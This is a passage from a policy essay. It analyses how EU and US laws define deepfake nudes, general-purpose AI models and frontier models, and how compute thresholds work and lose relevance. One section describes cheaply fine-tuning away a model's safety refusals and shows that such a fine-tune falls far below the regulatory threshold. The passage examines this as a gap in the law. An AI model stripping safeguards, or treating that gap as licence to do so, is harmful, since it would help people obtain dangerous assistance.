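| Realistic nude of a real person standing on the Moon | Doubtful | Yes |
| Realistic nude with a visible "AI-generated" label | Unclear | Yes |
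| Drawing or cartoon of a real person | No | No |
| Realistic nude of an invented person | No | No |

The larger difference is that a regulator in the EU examines what the system does. It can enter requests, check whether the system reliably produces realistic nudes, and act before anyone publishes a picture. If one result in ten has a missing arm, the tool still has the prohibited function. By contrast, an American prosecutor has to prove that a particular picture was convincing, that a particular person published it, and that it caused harm or was meant to. The EU also requires consent to making the image, while the American crime depends on consent to publishing it.

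Grok would be a harder case than a dedicated undressing app because xAI could say that it built a general image tool. It would then matter whether realistic nudes were a foreseeable and reproducible result and whether xAI had adequate safeguards. Targeting the tool prevents many pictures at once, but not those that the definition of the material leaves out, such as Grok's bikini images.

Minnesota has taken a similar approach with a ban on nudification technology, due to take effect on 1 August 2026. MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) reported that xAI sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that xAI was challenging the whole law before anyone had enforced it, and had effectively conceded that many of the law's applications were constitutional.

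### Why American definitions are narrow

American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Long-standing exceptions include obscenity, defamation, fraud and sexual images of real children. False statements don't automatically fall within an exception. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals.

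Each part of the definition of "digital forgery" serves a constitutional purpose. The requirement of an identifiable individual ties the crime to a real victim. According to Cole, a federal appeals panel held in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse material at home when it depicts no real child, although the defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing it. The realism test protects caricature. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused damages to a preacher mocked in a magazine's crude sexual parody, partly because no one could reasonably have taken it as fact.

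Before the Act passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argued that it fitted within established limits on speech. In a law review note, Greeno (2025) argued that the Act's wording was too ambiguous and its exceptions too few, and proposed amendments to help it survive a legal challenge.

### Election fakes and *Kohls v. Bonta*

California's legislature passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024. AB 2839 barred people from distributing materially deceptive media about candidates around elections. AB 2655 required large platforms to act on such material when users reported it. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, challenged both laws. When the governor signed AB 2839, he cited a Kohls video that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself the "ultimate diversity hire" (Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted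 deepfake campaign ads* (2024)). X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also sued.

AB 2839 had a realism test much like the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covering only media that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record. According to the preliminary order in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024), the state defended the law as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, and relied on a safe harbour for parody. But satirists could use the safe harbour only if they labelled their work as manipulated. Judge John Mendez found that a label of the required size would fill the screen in a video like Kohls's, and he blocked most of the law.

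In August 2025, Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, struck down AB 2839 entirely, holding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" (quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025). The definition of harm was a particular problem because it covered fakes reasonably likely to damage a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and so treated flattering fakes differently from hostile ones. Speakers also could not easily predict what would hurt a campaign. Mendez found that the definition was not one of the "objective, workable standards" that could survive a vagueness challenge, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (HLLI), which represents Kohls.

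The TAKE IT DOWN Act also refers to harm, but prosecutors must prove intended or actual harm to the person shown, and the crime excludes pictures on matters of public concern. A fake about a candidate during an election will nearly always be a matter of public concern. Copying the Act's realism test into an election law would therefore leave out the harm requirement and the public-concern exclusion, which make the Act easier to defend.

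AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Mendez held that Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, overrode it. The state appealed, and its opponents defend the ruling on both Section 230 and free-speech grounds, as HLLI recounts. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supports them. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled yet, and if it relies on Section 230, it may not address the definitions. In X's challenge to Minnesota's election deepfake law, a judge found in December 2025 that X lacked standing for its Section 230 claim, and the free-speech claim is on hold, according to FindLaw.

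### Whether realism should matter

A convincing fake does damage that an obvious one doesn't, because employers and relatives may believe it and the victim has to prove that something never happened. A realism test also gives cartoonists and satirists some certainty, since they can tell before publishing that nobody will mistake a drawing for a photograph. Without the test, they would have to rely on the phrase "public concern" and might not learn what it means until trial.

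An office worker whose colleagues pass round an obviously fake nude of her still loses control of how they see her. The EU justified its ban on grounds of dignity, autonomy and private life, none of which depends on deception, yet it left out cartoons. A strict test of whether a fake looks real also excludes images with visible flaws, whether the forger left them by accident or added them on purpose. Better image generators will make accidental flaws rarer, but they won't stop people from adding deliberate ones.

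American legislators could adopt the EU's test and ask whether the face and body look real, regardless of the setting or caption. That would cover labelled fakes and still exclude drawings. It might be constitutional, because the supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing genuine intimate photographs, which deceive nobody. Those courts were protecting privacy, though, and an image that everyone knows is fake reveals nothing private about its subject. Since it deceives no one either, a court would have to accept the humiliation itself as the injury. That would be difficult to argue after *Falwell*, at least for public figures.

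## General-purpose models: the test of generality

The EU also regulates the models inside AI products. A model is the trained component that produces the output, and a system is the finished product built around it, such as a chatbot with its website. Thousands of products can share one model, and the product makers usually can't inspect it.

The AI Act therefore imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models". They must document the model for the AI Office, inform companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A general-purpose model also carries "systemic risk" if its abilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then test for serious dangers and reduce them. Only general-purpose models can get that label, so the provider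 of a model that fails the test of generality has neither set of duties, however dangerous the model is.

### The elements of Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) starts with "an AI model", a term the Act never defines, as Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues note in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. The article mentions training on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its data, such as the next word, without labels from people. The word "including" introduces this as an example, so a model trained another way can also qualify.

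To count as general-purpose, a model must display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". These conditions overlap heavily, but competence matters separately. In one of the Commission's examples, a sound-effects model can also produce speech, but it isn't general because its speech doesn't stay consistent over a brief conversation.

It must also be possible to integrate the model into a variety of other systems. This requirement excludes very few models, since a company could put even a chess model into a phone app, a teaching website and a toy. The definition also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

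"Significant", "competently" and "wide" are all matters of degree. Recital 98 gives a simpler test, under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. The Act does not specify how much data is "large".

### The 10^23 criterion

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set criteria that providers can check. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

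The Commission thought it impossible to list every task that would prove generality. Compute is easier, because a developer can estimate it from two numbers. For many large language models, the guidelines use this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 1.54 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the threshold.

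Combining model size and training data into one number produces some odd results. Of the models the Commission used to set the line, one has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so it falls below the line at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another is above the line at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP with 600 million parameters, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Recital 98 describes models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data, which suggests the opposite result, at least if 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount.

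The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Universities and research non-profits had trained several of the example models behind that figure purely for research. The Commission later decided that these models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover, and raised the threshold tenfold.

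The Commission's final guidelines also changed which types of output count. The draft criterion covered text and images, and the final one added speech and video but limited images to those made from text. The draft had suggested that a model trained only on code might be too narrow to count as general-purpose, even at 10^23 FLOP. The final guidelines treat code as text and drop that example. The provider of a coding model can still argue that coding is a narrow set of tasks, but can no longer cite the Commission's example.

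The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". A model can be too narrow to count as general-purpose even if it exceeds the threshold, and some models below the threshold can still qualify. Neither the threshold nor the list of outputs appears to have changed since July 2025. The AI Office published more answers in 2026, but the summary in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* mentions no new thresholds.

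### The Commission's examples

The guidelines apply the criterion to a series of imaginary models:

| What the model is trained to do | Compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate text, from broad internet data | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Generate text, but with a narrow range of abilities | 10^22 | No | No |
| Transcribe speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Read text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
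| Sharpen or repair images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Generate music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Play chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Model weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

The transcription model meets the criterion because it produces text, but the Act's definition excludes it because it can only write down what someone said. Training it with a hundred times more compute would presumably make it better at transcription but no more general.

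The image-sharpening example doesn't quite fit the final criterion, because the model makes images from other images, not from text. The Commission treats the model as meeting the criterion simply because it generates images. This wording seems to be left over from the draft, and it doesn't change the result because the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose anyway.

The music example is harder to defend. The Commission accepts that a text-to-image model may be general because it can make a wide range of pictures, which suit many tasks. A music model can make a film score, an advertising jingle or a lullaby, yet the Commission calls that a narrow set of tasks. Recital 99 even lists audio among the kinds of content that large generative models can flexibly produce.

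This matters mostly for copyright. The AI Act doesn't require the developer of a music generator to have a copyright policy or publish a summary of its training content, so musicians lose an easy way to learn whether the developer used their recordings. EU copyright law still lets them reserve their rights against text and data mining, but they would have to find evidence of a breach themselves.

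Text-to-speech models, including those that clone voices, also fall outside the definition, but Article 50's duty to mark artificial output still applies to systems built on them.

### Narrow but dangerous models

Biological design tools are models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences, mostly for medicine and research. Someone could also use one to try to make a toxin more potent or help a virus evade immunity. The guidelines don't mention these tools, and their closest example is the model of physical systems. A tool trained only on protein sequences doesn't generate language in the Commission's sense, and designing proteins looks like a narrow set of tasks. Its developer could train it with 10^26 FLOP and have no duties as a model provider.

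The Commission can't fix this case by case, because it can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose. The Act also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of general-purpose models.

A better measure of generality wouldn't help either. Burden and colleagues propose testing models directly in four areas:

- attention and search
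- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The proposed tests would compare a model's performance with that of humans and combine the results into one measure of generality. This would follow Article 3(63) more closely than counting arithmetic operations does, but a protein model would probably fail most of the tests. It could therefore fall outside the definition, which depends on how many things a model can do, even though the danger comes from one of its abilities.

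There is a reasonable case for treating narrow models differently. The duties exist largely because companies that build on a general-purpose model need to understand it, whatever they use it for. A narrow model has a more predictable use, which the law can regulate directly. Regulating use works for CV sorting, credit scoring and exam marking, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as high-risk, whatever kind of model the software contains. It doesn't work for protein design, which isn't on the list.

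Other laws apply at later stages. The EU's dual-use regulation controls exports of listed pathogens and related technology, and national criminal law punishes people who make biological weapons. Neither makes a developer test a design tool before releasing it.

### Small models

A language model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is normally outside the definition, although it may run on a laptop and write fluent scam emails. Developers keep getting better results from the same amount of compute, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

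Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, makes this easier. Below the systemic-risk level, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the small model's parameters, not the compute used to train the large model or generate its answers.

The Commission accepts that, as an exception, a model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. But the provider makes the first assessment and has little reason to volunteer that its model qualifies. The provider can also estimate compute by any reasonable method it believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP could honestly estimate 9.5 × 10^22, which would put the model below the threshold.

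The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and expects providers to have checked the criteria already. In November, campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. Their concern was the most advanced models, whose providers must notify the Commission when they cross 10^25 FLOP, but no provider has to notify it about crossing 10^23 FLOP.

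Leaving out small models does less harm than leaving out biological tools, because requiring documentation and a copyright policy wouldn't stop a scammer. The companies that build on a small model lose more, since they can't demand information about it under these rules. If someone puts the model into a chatbot or a recruitment tool, the duties for those systems apply whatever the model's size. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, don't depend on compute either.

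### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many European companies adapt an existing model instead of training their own, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own customer letters.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as the indicator, with a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^24 FLOP.

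Often the company can't find out or estimate the original figure. It then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model, compute unknown | Threshold | Line for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | 10^23 FLOP | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Whether a company that modifies a model counts as a provider therefore depends on what the original developer publishes. Suppose a company spends 10^25 FLOP on modifying a model that took 10^26 to train. If the developer has published that figure, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^25 and the company stays below it. If the company can't know or estimate the figure, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^24 and the company becomes a provider.

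The draft set fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission switched to a proportion because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so the same change could exceed a fixed threshold on a large model but not on a small one.

A Commission spokesperson defended the rule, saying that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Without some threshold, the bank would need a copyright policy and a public training summary for a model it had modified to write polite letters. Even a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and data when it modifies a model without systemic risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

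### Fine-tunes that remove safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent. Undoing this training takes little compute because any information about the subject is still in the model, and only the refusals have to be removed.

Suppose someone downloads a systemic-risk model with 400 billion parameters, whose training compute is unknown. He fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of a model obligingly answering such requests, each 1,000 tokens long. That makes 10 million tokens, so the Commission's formula gives:

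6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

The threshold is 3.3 × 10^24, about 140,000 times higher. He would have to train the model on about 1.4 trillion tokens to reach it.

In the 2025 draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that fine-tuning a model to be highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge could alter its risk profile. They suggest comparing the model's behaviour before and after a modification, or using indicators that are easier to measure once experiments have shown that these predict the change. Direct comparison would be much better at detecting that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, but it would require extensive testing, the sort of burden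 the Commission wanted to spare the bank.

The Commission might still be able to pursue the man, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also treats significant change as the main test. But in its answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. He could reasonably say he relied on that answer.

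Otherwise, responsibility stays with the original developer, who must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. The Commission accepts that the developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above a third will change the risk, which suggests the developer should foresee the effect of smaller ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for limiting in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. If the original model doesn't carry systemic risk, its developer has no such duty.

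The rules for AI systems can cover some modifications because they depend on what a product is for or what it does. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute it used. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI can be hard to discern, so these rules are easiest to apply when the company advertises the new use.

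The ban on tools that make intimate images of people without their consent doesn't depend on compute either. Someone could fine-tune an open image model to undress people in photographs with very little compute. The ban applies if they sell it as an app, but if they only upload the weights (the trained parameters), they may fall outside the rules for both AI systems and general-purpose models. Under recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, and the fine-tune is far too small to make them the provider of a new general-purpose model. A person who downloads the weights and uses them privately isn't a deployer. Criminal law may apply if that person publishes the pictures, since a 2024 directive requires member states to make sharing such fakes a crime by June 2027.

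## Frontier models: the training-compute test

Lawmakers also set much higher training-compute thresholds to identify the few models whose developers must guard against disasters such as a large cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. The EU sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois set it at 10^26. Whether a model exceeds the threshold depends on how much computation was used to develop it and which computation the law counts.

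### Counting the operations

The six in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

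6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is well above the EU threshold and just below the American one. The company would normally have systemic-risk duties for the model under EU law, but no duties for it under the three states' frontier-model laws.

The formula assumes a "dense" model, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Many large models are a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of the parameters. For these models, P should count only the parameters used for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's line too. Outsiders who know only a model's size can therefore misjudge its training compute by a factor of ten.

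A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 35% of that speed, would finish training the dense model in about 30 days.

All of this describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model and apply reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model must generate its attempts before learning from them. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes the usual six.

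Suppose the company's model writes 1.4 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them. The learning takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 9.84 × 10^25, still under the American threshold. If the company also counts the compute used to write the attempts, reinforcement learning takes 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP and the total is 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

California's law counts "computing for" reinforcement learning. That probably includes the computing a model uses to write its attempts, since the model learns from them. It is less clear whether a developer must also count the computing used by a second model that grades the attempts, or by the simulated computers in which an AI agent practises.

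### What each law counts

A provider whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), but can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the compute used for everything intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model).

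The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts both whole-number and floating-point operations towards its threshold. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so in principle a developer could stay under its threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic. Neither law adjusts for precision, so an 8-bit floating-point operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, although it takes much less time and energy.

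California's total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so a model can become a frontier model after its release. If the company in the example skipped the earlier reinforcement learning but then did 2 × 10^24 FLOP of it every month, the sixth update would put the model over the threshold.

SB 53 has no rebuttable presumption and gives officials no power to designate a smaller model as a frontier model. Only a "foundation model", meaning one built for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, can be a frontier model. A protein-design tool trained with 10^27 FLOP would probably fail that test, as it would in the EU. Among developers of frontier models, the heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

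*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, says the law inspired those in New York and Illinois. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test as SB 53, and Illinois also uses 10^26. Both states will probably face the same questions as California about what to count.

The American figure comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but state law still uses the number.

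### Distillation and synthetic data

What counts as training compute matters most for a small model that learns from a larger one. Suppose the company uses its trillion-parameter model as a "teacher" for a "student" with 100 billion parameters. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens of text, using two operations per parameter for each token, and the student trains on all of it.

| Compute counted | Total for the student (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
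|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Training the student, and the teacher's writing | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Both of those, and training the teacher | 1.16 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

In the EU, the student exceeds the threshold because recital 111 counts compute used to generate synthetic data. The Commission's draft guidelines would have counted the teacher model as well, an approach that *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supported. That paper compared the draft with guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and agreed with the Forum that developers shouldn't have to count openly available resources. On that view, the developer of a student trained on a public collection of AI-written text would count only the student's own training.

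SB 53's definition doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data. A developer could argue that the student is a new model, not a modification of a "preceding foundation model", so only the first row counts. California's Attorney General could reply that the law lists what the total "shall include" without ruling out anything else, and that generating a model's training data is part of training it. The developer's reading seems closer to the text. Under that reading, a company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher, never release it, and sell a student that isn't a frontier model. The teacher would still be covered, because SB 53 also regulates models that a developer uses internally.

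Counting the teacher's training compute is difficult in practice. A developer can distil another company's model by buying access and saving its answers, but then has no way to find out how much compute the teacher took to train.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if they cost at least $5 million to build. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* said that version went further than a compute threshold alone, and warned that different definitions in every state would become hard to comply with.

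### Compute after training

A developer can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it work longer on each answer, for example by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. This use of computing power is called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of how governments might regulate inference, reports that no existing threshold attaches a duty to it.

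The review lists four ways, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute for inference. California's definition would cover some of the first three because it counts fine-tuning and modifications, but it wouldn't cover the fourth. The review still describes compute thresholds as useful for an initial screening of models, but not for governing what happens to a model after training.

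### Why lawmakers chose compute

Researchers found around 2020 that language models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text they haven't seen, falls along a smooth curve as developers train them with more compute. The relationships that describe this curve are called scaling laws. They let a developer train a few small models and predict the loss of a much larger one fairly well. Lower loss has generally meant better performance on other tasks too, so a legislator who wanted a law to cover the most capable models could reasonably apply it to those trained with the most compute.

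Developers can also estimate compute before training, which is an advantage over tests of ability. Nobody can test a model for dangerous skills until it exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. But a company that books 100,000 chips for a month knows roughly how much compute it will use. SB 53 relies on this by defining a frontier developer to include anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute. In the EU, the two-week notification period can start as soon as a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold.

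Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold also spares small companies. In its findings, the California legislature said it wanted to alert the public to risks from the "very most advanced" systems without burdening companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

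Rijo calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake", which is true for developers, who have the records. But companies usually keep these figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI, a research group that makes such estimates, counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, according to Rijo. The earliest was OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023.

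GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the EU's line covers some models that are no longer exceptional. The American line, 10^26 FLOP, instead leaves out some models with known security weaknesses. When California enacted SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that analysts thought only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, were above that line. It also reported that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were below it, although American government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models.

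### Anthropic's disclosure

The Carnegie Endowment expected the other major companies to cross 10^26 FLOP soon, but warned that better algorithms might let developers train riskier models below that threshold. A year later, both seem to have happened. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

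Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude and that some models had used considerably less than 10^26. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported his conclusion that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted his clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The models therefore fall below California's threshold on most readings of its counting method.

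Anthropic didn't give a figure for each model. A commenter on the forum thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the line and several versions of the mid-sized Opus below it. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer because of its largest models, and SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework and transparency reports only for those. The law also encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report serious safety incidents involving their other foundation models.

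A company whose models all fell below SB 53's compute threshold would have no duties under the law. The law's whistleblower protections would not bind it either, because they apply only to frontier developers. In the EU, a model trained with half of 10^26 FLOP is at five times the threshold, so most of the Claude models in question are probably covered there, though "considerably less" is vague enough that some may not be.

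The evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and an AI company has some reason to advertise that it trains efficiently. But the disclosure also helps competitors, as McCandlish acknowledged, and strengthens the case for regulating more of Anthropic's models. The company has called for a lower compute threshold. Without its voluntary statement, state officials might have kept assuming, as many outsiders did, that the leading Claude models legally counted as frontier models.

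### How quickly the lines lose their meaning

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute as follows:

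S = k × ln(F) + b

S is the capability score, F is the training compute, k shows how much a model gains from more compute, and b shows how good its algorithms are. Ordinarily it is hard to separate k from b, because developers adopt new methods and larger budgets at the same time. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. This gave an average k of 0.168. They found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a fixed score shrinks each year by a factor of:

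e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and would fall below 10^25 after about 1.3 years. The result is quite sensitive to the yearly gain:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the estimate comes from | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | Time until below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | Llama 2 only | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 years |
| 6× | Average of the three families | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
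| 9× | Models with the best algorithms, not the highest scores | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1 year |
| 20× | Llama 3.1 only | 5 × 10^24 | 9 months |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. If the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that required 10^26 FLOP on that day will require less than 10^25 from January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

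Ho and colleagues considered their estimate highly uncertain, with a full range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. They distrusted the Llama 3.1 result, which they couldn't explain, but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also removed distilled models from the data, so the estimate excludes one of the main ways of getting more ability from less compute.

The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements do little for small models and much more for large ones. Ho and colleagues thought compute requirements might be falling faster around 10^25 FLOP than around 10^21, but didn't have enough data to check. If so, the legal thresholds are becoming outdated faster than the average suggests, and developers with small budgets are catching up more slowly.

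How well a fixed compute threshold works depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold will gradually miss models as dangerous as those it once caught, because training them will take less compute. If the aim is to monitor the newest and strongest models, a fixed threshold can work for as long as the leading developers keep increasing their compute. California's findings mostly describe the second aim. Anthropic's disclosure weakens the case for a fixed threshold even for that aim, because some of its models advanced the frontier without crossing the threshold.

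### What compute still predicts

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether compute still predicts performance. They used results for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated more than 2,000 others, nearly all of them open, on six benchmarks. Because fine-tuning makes models with the same pretraining compute perform very differently, they drew a curve for each benchmark showing the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. This curve approximates the best score developers can achieve with that much compute.

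The researchers then divided the public results, which ran to March 2025, into four periods. They fitted the curve to each period and checked whether it still matched the results in the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the curve hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| BBH | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
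| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a close fit, but it is less reassuring for a regulator, because a drop from 98% to 96% means that twice as many models as expected are beating the curve, and those are the models a regulator would most want to know about. Each test also looked only one period ahead, or about three months. When applied to other models released up to March 2026, the curves held up well except in mathematics.

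The mathematics results are closer to what Ho and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best models with 13 billion parameters went from about 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period studied. On MMLU-Pro, models of that size reached only 52%, and larger models kept their advantage. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, which may be why they found such rapid gains.

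So compute seems to remain a decent guide to how much a model knows and a poorer one to how well it reasons. That is awkward for laws on catastrophic risk, because one of the dangers they name, breaking into computer systems, depends heavily on reasoning through many steps. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains in mathematics came mainly from models with the most compute, so a threshold still has some use. But models below a fixed threshold will reason better every year. The study's data include few of the largest closed models, whose compute is mostly secret, and measure only pretraining compute, while California counts a wider total.

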